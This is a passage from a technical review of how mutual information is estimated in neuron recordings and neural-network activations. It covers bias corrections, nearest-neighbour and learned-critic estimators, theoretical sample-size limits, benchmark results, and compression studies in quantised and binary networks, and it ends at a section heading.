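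Any entropy estimator can be badly wrong when the sample is too small. Suppose one source chooses evenly among 2³⁰ patterns and another among 2⁴⁰. A sample of 1,000 from either source will almost certainly contain 1,000 different patterns, so the two samples look alike. The entropies are 30 and 40 bits, so any estimator must be wrong by at least 5 bits for one of them.

Liam Paninski's 2003 paper *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* showed that common estimators, including the plug-in and Miller–Madow ones, approach the true value if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples. If an analyst adds bins as fast as samples, the error may never disappear, even with unlimited data. Paninski also showed that standard confidence intervals can greatly understate the error, because they measure random variation and miss the bias.

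In the same paper, Paninski considered estimators that add up one contribution for each bin, determined by how many samples fall in it. He chose the contributions to minimise an upper bound on the largest error that any distribution could cause. The bound gives the analyst a guarantee along with the estimate, but it is too loose to be useful if there are far more possible responses than samples.

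### How many trials the corrections need

Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, compared the Panzeri–Treves formula, extrapolation, Paninski's bounds, the Nemenman–Shafee–Bialek prior and shuffling within a stimulus. They recommended combining shuffling with any of the other four methods, which gave unbiased estimates even when the number of trials per stimulus only equaled the number of possible responses.

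In *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG*, Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion with simulated electrical signals from the visual cortex. They sorted the power at two frequencies into six bins each, giving 36 possible responses, and asked how much these revealed about which of 102 film scenes a monkey was watching. The table gives the number of trials per scene divided by the number of possible responses, so a value of 3 means about 108 trials per scene.

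| Method | Trials per stimulus for each possible response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 32 in one simulation, about 100 in another | Ince and colleagues; Magri and colleagues |
| Panzeri–Treves formula or extrapolation | about 3 | Magri and colleagues |
| Extrapolation or shuffle subtraction, two neurons | more than 4 | Lorenz and colleagues |
| Shuffling within a stimulus, plus a correction | 1 to 2 | Magri and colleagues |

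These corrections reduce the data requirement by a factor of 10 to 100, but the number of possible responses grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Each additional binary neuron doubles that number, so a hundredfold saving allows only six or seven more.

Corrections also add random variation, so Ince and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate when the only question is whether a neuron responds to the stimulus. The analyst can compare it with estimates from shuffled data, since both include the error from having few samples. Comparing amounts of information between experiments, however, requires a correction.

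### Decoding the stimulus first

Analysts can also avoid the long list of response patterns by training a decoder, a program that guesses the stimulus from the response, on some of the trials. On the remaining trials, they record how often each stimulus leads to each guess in a confusion table, then compute the mutual information from that table. For example, a decoder that identifies ten stimuli correctly 80% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly, yields 1.97 of the possible 3.32 bits.

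The guess depends only on the response, so by the data processing inequality, the true information in the guess cannot exceed that in the response. Decoding therefore gives a lower bound. A poor decoder makes the bound loose, and even a good one loses some information because a single guess does not include the decoder's confidence.

The table still comes from a limited sample. With ten stimuli and 1,000 test trials, a decoder that guesses at random can produce a false estimate of 81/1,386, or about 0.06 bits. Unless the analyst corrects for this error, the estimate can exceed the information in the response. But the error stays small however many neurons the experimenter records, because the table always has ten rows and ten columns.

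Panzeri and Treves discuss an early version in which a small neural network estimated the probability of each stimulus. They considered the information lost in the decoder a bigger problem for it than limited sampling. Describing a response in more detail cannot lower the true information, but in some published results it lowered the measured value.

Decoding works well for estimating I(T;Y) in a classifier, because there are few labels and the later layers already act as a decoder. For I(X;T), the confusion table would need a row and a column for every input, which makes decoding unsuitable.

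### Bins and smoothing in neuroscience

Simon Laughlin's 1981 study of the fly's eye described a biological counterpart to bins. A cell with a limited number of distinguishable response levels transmits the most information when it uses them all equally often. Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and compared these frequencies with the responses of large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the light receptors. The cells responded most steeply to changes among the most common contrasts, so each response level covered about the same share of the contrasts a fly would see.

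An analyst can do something similar by choosing bins that each contain the same number of responses. Magri and colleagues did this, which made their 36 combinations about equally likely and brought H(T) close to log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. They recommend it as a way to keep most of the information with few bins. Neurons respond differently on repeated trials, so H(T|X) still has to be measured and the information can vary. A deterministic network has no such variation, so equally full bins fix a single unit's result in advance, as with the adaptive bins of Chelombiev and colleagues.

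Using more bins preserves more information but increases the sampling error. Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many bins as there are trials per stimulus, and correcting the result. They also recommend at least as many trials per stimulus as there are stimuli, because fewer bins than stimuli may not be enough to tell the stimuli apart.

Some neuroscientists also smooth the responses with a Gaussian kernel, which has the same effect as the added noise that Saxe and colleagues used for their larger networks. Panzeri and Treves found that smoothing before binning made the estimates settle faster, but at a value much too low. In their simulations, the information lost through smoothing exceeded the sampling error that remained, so they advised binning without smoothing unless there was another reason to smooth.

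The information in real neurons has a finite true value because their variability limits it. Sheintuch and colleagues used this to remove the effect of bin size. They divided the mouse's position into smaller and smaller bins, corrected each estimate for limited sampling, and extrapolated to a bin size of zero. This gave 1.78 bits per spike, compared with 1.90 when they extrapolated from uncorrected estimates. The same procedure cannot recover I(X;T) for a deterministic tanh network with continuous inputs, where the true value is infinite.

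### From neurons to activations

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, tested the plug-in estimate on artificial data that resemble a layer of binary units. The units were independent of one another, so the true entropy was known exactly. They drew 1,000 samples for each layer size from 1 to 20 units and repeated this 20 times. The estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight units. With more units it levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, because almost every sample was a different pattern.

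The table gives the expected values for units that are on half the time. The last column adds the Miller–Madow term, using the number of different patterns in the sample as R.

| Units | Possible patterns | True entropy, bits | Plug-in estimate | With Miller–Madow term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 7.80 | 7.98 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 9.15 | 9.61 |
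| 12 | 4,096 | 12 | 9.73 | 10.37 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 9.96 | 10.69 |

The correction works well at eight units and poorly at twelve. A sample of 1,000 cannot contain more than 1,000 different patterns, so the correction never adds more than 0.72 bits, even when the estimate is 10 bits too low.

Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that about 800 samples are enough for layers of up to seven binary units, and 10,000 samples for up to ten. The Miller–Madow term gives similar sample sizes. Keeping the error near 0.1 bits takes about seven samples per possible pattern, or 920 samples for seven units and 7,400 for ten. Twenty units, the width of the smaller hidden layers that Saxe and colleagues trained on MNIST, would need about 7.6 million samples, more than a hundred times the number of images in the dataset. A trained layer that uses only a few of its possible patterns needs far fewer samples,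 so width alone does not determine whether an estimate is reliable.

The ceiling can hide compression. Suppose the true I(X;T) of a binary layer falls from 40 bits to 15 during training, with the remaining patterns equally likely. An estimate from 10,000 images would fall only from 13.3 to 13.0 bits. Treating those images as the entire set of possible inputs avoids the sampling error, but it also caps the true value at 13.3 bits, so the true value would show the same small fall.

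The plug-in estimate of I(T;Y) also reaches its ceiling, the full entropy of the labels, if every image produces a different pattern, because each pattern then occurs with only one label in the sample. *Limitations to estimating mutual information in large neural populations* proves the corresponding result for brains. With enough neurons, the responses in a finite sample will almost certainly all differ, so the estimated information equals the entropy of the stimuli regardless of how the neurons actually respond.

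Even for a layer of ten binary units, 10,000 images may be too few to estimate I(T;Y). Suppose that there are ten classes of 1,000 images each and that an untrained layer is equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 patterns, whatever the class. The plug-in entropy is about 9.92 bits for the whole set but 9.15 bits within each class, so the estimate of I(T;Y) is 0.77 bits when the true value is zero. This error shrinks as training concentrates each class on fewer patterns, so the measured rise in I(T;Y) is smaller than the real one.

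The analyst needs more images, a coarser description of the activations or a narrower layer. Repeating the same images would not help, because a deterministic network responds identically every time. Nothnagel and Geiger trained their own binary networks and estimated the information only in layers they judged narrow enough for their sample size.

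## Do newer estimators cope with high-dimensional activations?

A plug-in estimate fails in a wide layer because almost every input produces its own activation pattern. Newer estimators do not count patterns. Some use distances between samples, some train a neural network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and some fit a model of the whole distribution. They can measure a few bits between variables with hundreds of dimensions if the dependence between the variables is simple enough. That makes them useful for I(T;Y), but they do not solve the problem with I(X;T) in a deterministic network.

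### Distances between samples

The best-known distance method comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, and usually goes by their initials, KSG. For each sample (x, t), it finds the k-th nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two samples as the larger of their distances in x and in t. It then counts the samples that lie closer than this in x alone, n_x, and in t alone, n_t. The estimate, in nats, is

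I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is therefore roughly the average of ln[kN / (n_x n_t)]. If X and T are independent, a fraction n_x/N of the samples is close in x and a fraction n_t/N is close in t, so about n_x n_t/N are close in both. That number is k, so the logarithm is zero. If X and T depend on each other, samples that are close in x tend to be close in t as well. The counts n_x and n_t are then smaller for the same k, and the estimate rises.

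The digamma terms come from an exact result. For any distribution, the logarithm of the probability within the distance to a point's k-th neighbour is, on average, ψ(k) − ψ(N). To convert this probability to a density, the method assumes that the density is constant within that distance.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) showed in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* that the assumption fails when T almost determines X, because the samples near any point then lie along a thin line and leave most of the surrounding square empty. Since n_x and n_t cannot fall much below k, the estimate cannot rise much above ln N, so the number of samples required grows exponentially with the true information. With k = 1 and 10,000 samples, the maximum estimate is 12.7 bits.

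Their example is T = X + ηU, where X and U are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. As η shrinks, the true mutual information grows like ln(1/η), without limit. A deterministic layer corresponds to η = 0. Gao and colleagues proposed fitting a thin, rotated rectangle to each point's neighbours, which assumes only that the dependence is locally linear. This lets the estimate exceed ln N, but the result depends on how thin the fitted rectangles are.

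Kernel density methods estimate the densities by adding up bell curves, then average the logarithm of the densities' ratio. They need enough samples for neighbouring curves to overlap. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) estimate in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each of D coordinates has a range A, and the density has features of size a, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^D. With ten features per coordinate and 20 coordinates, (A/a)^D is 10²⁰. The kernel formula of Saxe and colleagues avoids this problem only because it treats the test images as the entire distribution and the kernel as added noise.

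### Learned critics

Another family of estimators trains a program to distinguish real pairs of input and activations (x, t) from pairs in which the activations belong to some other input. The program can learn to do this if the activations reveal something about the input. The better it can do this, the higher the mutual information must be.

#### From Donsker and Varadhan to MINE

Let p be the distribution of real pairs and q the distribution of shuffled pairs, p(x)p(t). Write E_p and E_q for averages over each. In nats, the mutual information is E_p[ln(p/q)]. For any third distribution r,

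E_p[ln(p/q)] = E_p[ln(r/q)] + E_p[ln(p/r)].

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so I(X;T) ≥ E_p[ln(r/q)].

Now take any bounded function f(x, t), called the critic, and use it to build r:

r = q e^f / E_q[e^f].

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this choice, ln(r/q) = f − ln E_q[e^f], and so

I(X;T) ≥ E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f].

This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, with the proof from the appendix of *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018). The two sides are equal when r = p, which happens when f = ln(p/q) plus any constant.

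For example, suppose X is a fair coin flip and T always equals X, so the true mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose also that the critic gives c to a matching pair and 0 to any other. Real pairs always match, so the first average is c. Half of the shuffled pairs match, so the second average is (e^c + 1)/2. The bound is 0 bits at c = 0, 0.55 bits at c = 1 and 0.93 bits at c = 3, and it approaches 1 bit as c grows.

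*MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, uses a neural network as the critic. It computes both averages on a batch of samples, adjusts the network to raise the bound, and repeats. But the formula is guaranteed to be a lower bound only when the averages are exact. *On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) lists three reasons why MINE loses this guarantee in practice: it trains on a limited number of samples, the critic can overfit them, and the average of e^f can be numerically unstable.

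#### NWJ, SMILE and InfoNCE

Three other estimators change the second term of the bound. NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, replaces ln E_q[e^f] with E_q[e^(f−1)]. The result is still a lower bound because ln u is never more than u/e. It is looser for most critics, but it avoids the logarithm of a batch average, which biases MINE's training steps.

SMILE limits f to between −τ and τ in the second term, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the average. This makes the estimate steadier, but it can also make the second term too small, and the estimate then exceeds the true information.

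InfoNCE compares each input with all the activations in its batch. For a batch of B pairs, it computes

(1/B) Σᵢ ln [ e^f(xᵢ,tᵢ) / ( (1/B) Σⱼ e^f(xᵢ,tⱼ) ) ].

The sum over j includes the real pair, j = i, and all its terms are positive, so the numerator is never larger than the sum and the ratio in square brackets is never larger than B. The InfoNCE estimate therefore cannot exceed ln B, however good the critic is. With B = 128, the ceiling is log₂ 128 = 7 bits, because the critic is effectively picking the right activations from 128 candidates, and a perfect choice provides only 7 bits of information.

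### What no lower bound can guarantee

A larger batch raises the InfoNCE ceiling, but McAllester and Stratos proved a related limit for any method that, for every distribution, returns a number no higher than the true mutual information with at least 99% probability. Given N samples, where N is at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability, whatever the true value. For 10,000 samples, the limit is 33.8 bits.

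The intuition is easiest to see in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Suppose the critic's scores run from 0 to F. The bound computed from a sample is highest, at F, when every real pair scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. But an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in N samples, so the sample could be missing shuffled pairs that also score F. Those pairs would add e^F/N to the average of e^score over shuffled pairs, which was 1 in the sample. A cautious analyst has to allow for them, which lowers the bound to about F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N.

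The general proof for Kullback–Leibler divergences uses the same idea without a critic. Take any p and q, and mix a little of p into q:

q′ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Because q′ is at least p/N everywhere, the divergence of p from q′ is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from q′ include none that came from p, so they look just like samples from q. A procedure that must not overstate the divergence for q′ therefore cannot report more than ln N for q either, even if the true value is much larger. The proof for mutual information replaces a long tail of rare values with a shorter one, again without changing what a sample is likely to look like.

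*MINE* included a theorem stating that far fewer samples are enough for accurate estimates, but McAllester and Stratos found that its proof misapplied an inequality. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a high-confidence lower bound requires a sample size exponential in the mutual information.

The theorem limits only what an estimator can guarantee, so an estimator without a guarantee can still return a larger value that is accurate. McAllester and Stratos proposed using one model to estimate the entropy of X and another to estimate the entropy of X given the second variable, then subtracting the second estimate from the first. They tested this on a pair of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with 153 bits of mutual information. Their estimate was 150 bits, against 50 for MINE and 7 for InfoNCE with batches of 128. The test was favourable because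 they tuned every method using the known answer and their models had nearly the right form. On pairs of related news articles, whose true mutual information is unknown, the method gave 120 bits. On shuffled articles it gave −2.4 bits, which is close to the correct value of zero, although mutual information can't be negative.

Several different limits in this subject are close to log N, and they are easy to confuse. The table compares them for 10,000 samples.

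| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with batches of 128 | 7 bits | The formula cannot exceed the log of the batch size |
| KSG with k = 1 | 12.7 bits | Neighbour counts cannot fall below a minimum |
| Plug-in estimate | 13.3 bits | The sample has at most 10,000 different patterns |
| Guaranteed lower bound | 33.8 bits | Very different distributions can produce the same samples |
| True I(X;T) when the 10,000 inputs are the whole distribution | 13.3 bits | Each activation pattern identifies its input |

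Only the last row describes a property of the network. A plug-in value of 13.3 bits is guaranteed to be exact only if the analyst treats the dataset as the whole distribution.

### Generative models

Generative estimators model the distributions themselves, as entropy-difference estimators do. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer types.

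A normalising flow is a neural network that transforms data invertibly, usually into something close to a Gaussian. Invertible transformations preserve mutual information, so an analyst can transform X and T separately and measure the information between the results. If the results are jointly Gaussian, their mutual information is −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²), where the ρᵢ are the correlations between matched pairs of directions. But each can look Gaussian on its own without the two being jointly Gaussian, and the formula then misses any dependence that these correlations don't capture.

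MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn how a distribution changes as noise is gradually added. At each noise level, the model learns the score, the direction in which the density of the noisy x rises fastest. MINDE's conditional version learns the score twice, once with t known and once without. The mutual information is proportional to the average squared difference between these two scores, summed over all noise levels. If t carries no information about x, the scores are equal and the mutual information is zero.

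In practice the sum has to start at a small positive noise level, because the scores can become infinitely steep as the noise vanishes. Starting there removes little of the mutual information when the dependence is weak but much of it when the dependence is strong. For example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁹ have 14.4 bits of mutual information, and adding noise with a variance of 0.001 to each reduces this to 4.5 bits. For a deterministic layer, where the true value may be infinite, MINDE's estimate would therefore depend on the starting noise level, which is another resolution the analyst chooses.

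### Tests against known answers

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built 40 test problems by invertibly transforming distributions with known mutual information. The variables had up to 25 dimensions each in the main design and shared at most 2.9 bits. With 10,000 samples, kernel and histogram methods were not viable when the two variables had four or more dimensions in total. KSG was accurate on many problems but failed when only a few coordinates carried information. Its estimate was about 70% of the true value when two of five coordinate pairs were informative, and about 10% when two of 25 were. Neural critics could pick out the informative coordinates, and their estimates stayed stable.

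They also found that invertible transformations changed the estimates, although such transformations cannot change the true mutual information. One transformation twisted the plane into a spiral by rotating each point through an angle that grew with its distance from the center. For Gaussian variables, critics were accurate up to about 7.2 bits before the twist, but only up to about 2.9 bits after it. This is a serious problem for tracking a layer through training, because the estimate can rise or fall when the layer only rearranges its activations and loses no information.

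Foresti and colleagues extended the tests in 2026 to harder transformations and real images, and concluded that there is "no universal winner". In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics and needed much less computation. MINDE did best when there were many dimensions and a lot of shared information, though it needed more samples and tended to overestimate when it had few. In a test with 64 dimensions and 185 bits of mutual information, it recovered about 144 bits for Gaussian variables, but only about 72 after each coordinate was rescaled to a uniform distribution, which leaves the true value unchanged.

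For images, they paired pictures so that only a chosen property connected them, such as the digit shown or the brightness. The table gives the errors in bits. "Features" are the outputs of a network already trained to recognise the images.

| Estimator | MNIST pixels, same digit (true value 3.3) | MNIST pixels, brightness (7.2) | CIFAR-10, 16 features (3.3) | CIFAR-10, 512 features (3.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
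| KSG | too slow | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |
| MINE | 0.58 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| NWJ | 1.96 | 5.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | too slow | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MINDE, conditional | 0.74 | 1.34 | 0.17 | unstable |

The critics were nearly perfect on the features, even with 512 of them, but did much worse on MNIST pixels and failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. The number of dimensions therefore matters less than how hard the relevant property is to extract.

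Foresti and colleagues also conclude that the number of samples critics need grows exponentially with the true information. Their simplest example divides the range of X into n equal intervals and lets T be the interval that contains X. The information is log₂ n bits, and seeing every interval once takes at least n samples. That is about a thousand samples at 10 bits, a million at 20 bits and a trillion at 40 bits. In their discussion, they extend this conclusion to every estimator that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Their analysis of MINDE does make assumptions, and it finds that the required sample grows more slowly than the information if the information is spread thinly over many dimensions and the scores are smooth.

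Some failures come from limited numerical precision rather than sample size. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have 9.5 bits of mutual information, but an error of one millionth in the correlation changes that figure substantially, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is not much more precise than that.

### When a few hundred samples are enough

Abdelaleem and colleagues asked when critics can be trusted with realistic amounts of data. They drew ten hidden numbers for X and ten for Y (here a second variable, not a label), correlated so that the two sets shared 4 bits. Two fixed random networks then turned each set into 500 numbers. From 256 samples, fewer than the number of dimensions, their method estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. From 16,384 samples it estimated 3.7 ± 0.1, slightly too low. On the same data, KSG's estimates stayed between 1 and 2.8 bits. Two versions of MINDE gave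 131 and 412 bits even with the larger sample, though MINDE did well in some of the 2026 tests.

The method succeeds because the dependence has only ten latent dimensions, so ten numbers on each side carry all of it. When the researchers spread the same 4 bits over 100 latent dimensions, the critic networks recovered only part of the information, even with about 100,000 samples. With 500 latent dimensions, each pair of hidden numbers shared just 0.008 bits and no reliable estimate was possible. For a simplified Gaussian model, they derive that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows as the square of the latent dimension divided by the total information. Ten times as many latent dimensions therefore require about a hundred times as many samples.

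#### The protocol

They start with InfoNCE and a critic f(x, y) = g(x)·h(y), where g and h are networks that each reduce their input to k numbers. If the estimate comes close to the log of the batch size, they increase the batch size or switch to SMILE. When the mutual information is high, they recommend adding randomness to g and h, with a penalty that stops the networks from memorising individual samples. In a test where the true value was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 and plain SMILE rose far above 8 as the sample grew, while SMILE with the added randomness and penalty stayed accurate.

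The next step is to decide when to stop training the critic. On a small dataset, the training estimate rises past the true value without any visible sign of error. The estimate on held-out samples rises at first, then collapses as the critic overfits. Abdelaleem and colleagues stop where the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate from the same point in training. They argue that the held-out value is too low on average because the critic was fitted to other data. The training value lacks such a proof and requires the critic to be close to the best possible one. The main support for using it is that it worked on problems with known answers.

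They then check for limited-sampling bias much as Strong and colleagues did for the fly neuron. They divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates from the parts. They repeat this with larger k until the estimates stop rising. They plot the averages against γ and, if these lie on a straight line, extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. The value there is the final estimate, and the scatter around the line gives its error bars.

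To test for straightness, they fit the curve a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ². If |a₂| is more than a tenth of |a₁|, they drop the largest γ and try again. If only values of γ up to 5 are left, they report that the estimation has failed.

The protocol gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs of distorted MNIST images that shared only their digit; the true value was 3.3 bits. It also matched or improved on plain InfoNCE in most of the 40 problems from 2023.

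But the estimate can be wrong even when the line is straight. On one three-dimensional spiral problem with a true value of 1.47 bits, a small critic passed the straightness test but gave 1.00 ± 0.06 bits, while a larger critic gave 1.43 ± 0.07. The error bars cover only the scatter around the line, not the error from what the critic cannot learn. Repeating the procedure with a larger critic is a sensible check.

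### Do a network's activations meet the conditions?

Having few latent dimensions does not guarantee that I(X;T) can be estimated in a deterministic network. The dependence between a single continuous input and one tanh unit has one latent dimension, yet I(X;T) is infinite. Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol succeeded up to about 10 bits, but they did not test it on the information between a network's layers and its input. If the analyst treats the dataset as the whole distribution, the true value is finite, but it is usually log₂ N and needs no estimator.

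A critic would still return a number, and a simple case shows what it would mean. An analyst who has the network can build a critic without any training:

f(x, t) = −‖t − T(x)‖² / 2σ²,

where T(x) is the layer's activation for input x. The critic gives 0 to every real pair and a negative number to a mismatched one. Putting it into the InfoNCE formula, with all N samples as one batch, gives exactly the kernel density bound that Saxe and colleagues used, apart from the unit. In their bound σ was the size of the added noise, and here it sets how sharply the critic distinguishes similar activations.

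A trained critic has no explicit σ, but its architecture, clipping and stopping time also limit how sharply it can distinguish activations. If its estimate falls while the network trains, the activations may have moved closer together, or the critic may distinguish them less well in their new arrangement. Estimates from learned critics therefore still depend on resolution, which is harder to see without an explicit σ.

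In a network with built-in noise, I(X;T) is finite, so these estimators have a meaningful quantity to estimate. How well they work depends on how much information about the input the layer keeps. They can realistically handle a narrow layer that holds a few bits. Estimation is harder for a wide layer that preserves hundreds of independent details of an image, because it has many latent dimensions and a large I(X;T).

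These estimators are much better suited to I(T;Y). With ten classes it cannot exceed 3.3 bits, and the critic only has to identify the class, as in the MNIST test. Batch size still matters, because 1,000 equally common classes have an entropy of about 10 bits, and InfoNCE with batches of 128 could not measure the full amount.

A classifier that predicts Y from T gives an even simpler estimate. Its cross-entropy loss is, on average over new data, at least H(Y|T), so subtracting the loss from H(Y), which comes from the label frequencies, gives a lower bound on I(T;Y). If ten classes are equally common and the loss on held-out images is 0.2 bits, the layer holds at least about 3.1 bits of information about the label. McAllester and Stratos show that the sampling error of such a loss shrinks as 1/√N if the loss on any single example is bounded, so a few thousand images can be enough.

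Both methods measure only the label information that a critic or classifier can extract. The CIFAR-10 features were computed from the pixels, so they cannot contain more information about the label than the pixels do, yet critics succeeded on the features and failed on the pixels. A rise in estimated I(T;Y) during training, or from one layer to the next, may therefore mean only that the label information has become easier to extract.

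## Do small networks compress when the information is finite, and does it help?

The true I(X;T) of an ordinary tanh network cannot usefully fall, so most studies have measured a binned or noisy substitute. Another approach is to change the network so that it computes with coarse numbers or includes noise in its own calculations. I(X;T) is then finite, and training can change it. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to every hidden unit. Other researchers have used rounded activations, binary activations and dropout, a training technique that disturbs units at random. They found compression in many small networks but not in all, and no consistent link with accuracy.

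### Networks that round their activations

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 2^k values, usually 256 (k = 8). At each layer, the program tracked the smallest and largest activations over the epoch, spaced 256 levels evenly between them, and rounded every activation to the nearest level before passing it on. The gradient calculation ignored the rounding. Engineers use this method, called quantisation-aware training, to make networks small enough for phones.

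The rounding resembles binning, except that the next layer receives only the rounded values. No later layer can separate two inputs that produce the same pattern, so the data processing inequality holds. The analyst still has to choose k, but a value that is too small now shows up as lower accuracy.

On the 2017 task, Lorenzen and colleagues trained 50 networks of each type for 8,000 epochs and ran all 4,096 inputs through them. The table shows how I(X;T) changed with 8-bit activations.

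| Activation function | Earlier hidden layers | Last hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | Almost constant | Rose, with a brief dip, then fell | Rose, then fell |
| ReLU | Rose, with little or no fall | Rose, with a further slight rise after about epoch 1,800 | Rose, then fell |

Compression in the last hidden tanh layer is therefore not just an artefact of bins added afterwards, but most hidden layers do not compress at this precision. The ReLU result also answers the objection that Saxe and colleagues used bins of fixed width. Here the levels stretch with the layer's range, so multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves I(X;T) unchanged, and the hidden ReLU layers still did not compress.

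The layers lost almost no information with 32-bit activations, but with 4-bit activations the information planes looked much like the original binned ones. This may be because 4-bit rounding and the original binning both group large activations together. Four bits give 16 levels between −1 and 1, spaced 0.133 apart, so any activation above 0.933 rounds to 1. The highest of the 30 bins used in 2017 also starts at 0.933. In both cases, a tanh unit saturates once its input exceeds about 1.7, whereas with 256 levels the input has to exceed about 3.1.

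The 4-bit networks were slightly less accurate than the others. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that binning had discarded information that ordinary networks need. But the drop was small, so most of the discarded detail cannot have mattered much for this task.

They also trained some networks on shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs before switching to the correct ones. During the first stage the networks learned nothing useful about the correct labels, yet the hidden layers' I(T;Y), measured with the correct labels, increased along with I(X;T). A layer that separates more inputs holds more information about anything those inputs determine, including labels the network has never been trained on. A rise in I(T;Y) therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is learning its task.

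#### Handwritten digits

Lorenzen and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. Two 8-bit units have 65,536 possible patterns, fewer than the 70,000 images in the dataset, so some images must share a pattern. I(X;T) rose in the last three hidden layers and then fell slightly around epoch 1,500. ReLU layers can therefore compress, but this network labelled only about 90% of the digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST.

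Widening the narrowest layer to four units gave similar curves at higher values and an accuracy of about 95%. A network with four layers of ten units and a small convolutional network were also more accurate, but their hidden layers stayed close to the maximum information throughout training. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the information bottleneck, computed exactly, is "a limited tool for analysing deep learning".

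### What "exact" means

Lorenzen and colleagues describe their values as exact, meaning exact for the dataset they used. On the 2017 task, the values are exact without qualification because the dataset contains all 4,096 possible inputs. On MNIST, they are exact for an image drawn at random from the 70,000 in the dataset. As estimates for handwritten digits in general, they have the usual limited-sampling bias of plug-in estimates and cannot exceed log₂ 70,000, or 16.1 bits. Lorenzen and colleagues say that they leave out this sampling uncertainty.

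Nothnagel and Geiger criticise the study on this point. A layer of eight 8-bit units has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁹, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. They use a theoretical result about k possible patterns. In the worst case, the plug-in estimate is as accurate as the best estimator only when N is at least of the order of

k² / (log₂ k)².

For ten binary units this gives about 10,000 samples, and for eight 8-bit units about 8 × 10³⁴.

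This requirement is stricter than necessary, because an estimate can be accurate enough without matching the best possible one. By the Miller–Madow formula, about seven samples per possible pattern keep the error near 0.1 bits. For this layer, that is about 10²⁰ samples, which is still far more than anyone could collect.

The criticism does not apply to the 2017 task, because running all 4,096 inputs gives the mutual information exactly. But Nothnagel and Geiger used only about 800 of them, which added avoidable sampling error.

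On MNIST, the criticism is correct if the aim is to learn about digits in general. Nothnagel and Geiger accept that a layer needs far fewer samples if it uses few of its possible patterns, but an analyst does not know in advance how many it uses. The wider networks of Lorenzen and colleagues kept nearly all the images in the dataset distinct, so the estimates were about as high as the dataset allows and could have missed a large fall in the information about digits in general.

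### The 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger avoided this problem by using binary units and measuring mainly layers of ten units or fewer. A binary unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope of this function is zero on both sides of the step, so gradient descent could not use it to adjust the weights. When computing gradients, they therefore treated the slope as 1 for sums between −1 and 1, and as 0 elsewhere. The weights stayed at full precision.

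They trained 125 configurations three times each, for 3,000 epochs, on the 2017 task, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Many configurations differed only in the strength of weight decay. They measured compression as the drop from the highest I(X;T) during training to the average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. A layer that peaks at 10 bits and ends at 7.5 has compressed by 25%.

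In a large majority of the experiments, the network compressed by at least 25%. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, the information in the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the layer had reduced the images to little more than one pattern per digit. Stronger weight decay often increased compression, most clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10.

This measure covers more than the second phase reported in 2017. It is positive whenever a layer's information ends below its peak, even if it is rising again by then. For example, the last hidden layer of a FashionMNIST network lost information and later regained much of it. A CIFAR-10 network compressed at the start of training, before it had learned much about the labels.

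I(X;T) was highest in the first epoch in all three networks that the paper plots in detail. A binary unit outputs 0 or 1 however small its weights are, so an untrained layer already produces many different patterns. In an untrained tanh network, small weights keep the activations close to zero, so they fall into a few bins. The early rise in the binned measurements may therefore be due as much to small starting weights as to learning.

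#### Information and accuracy

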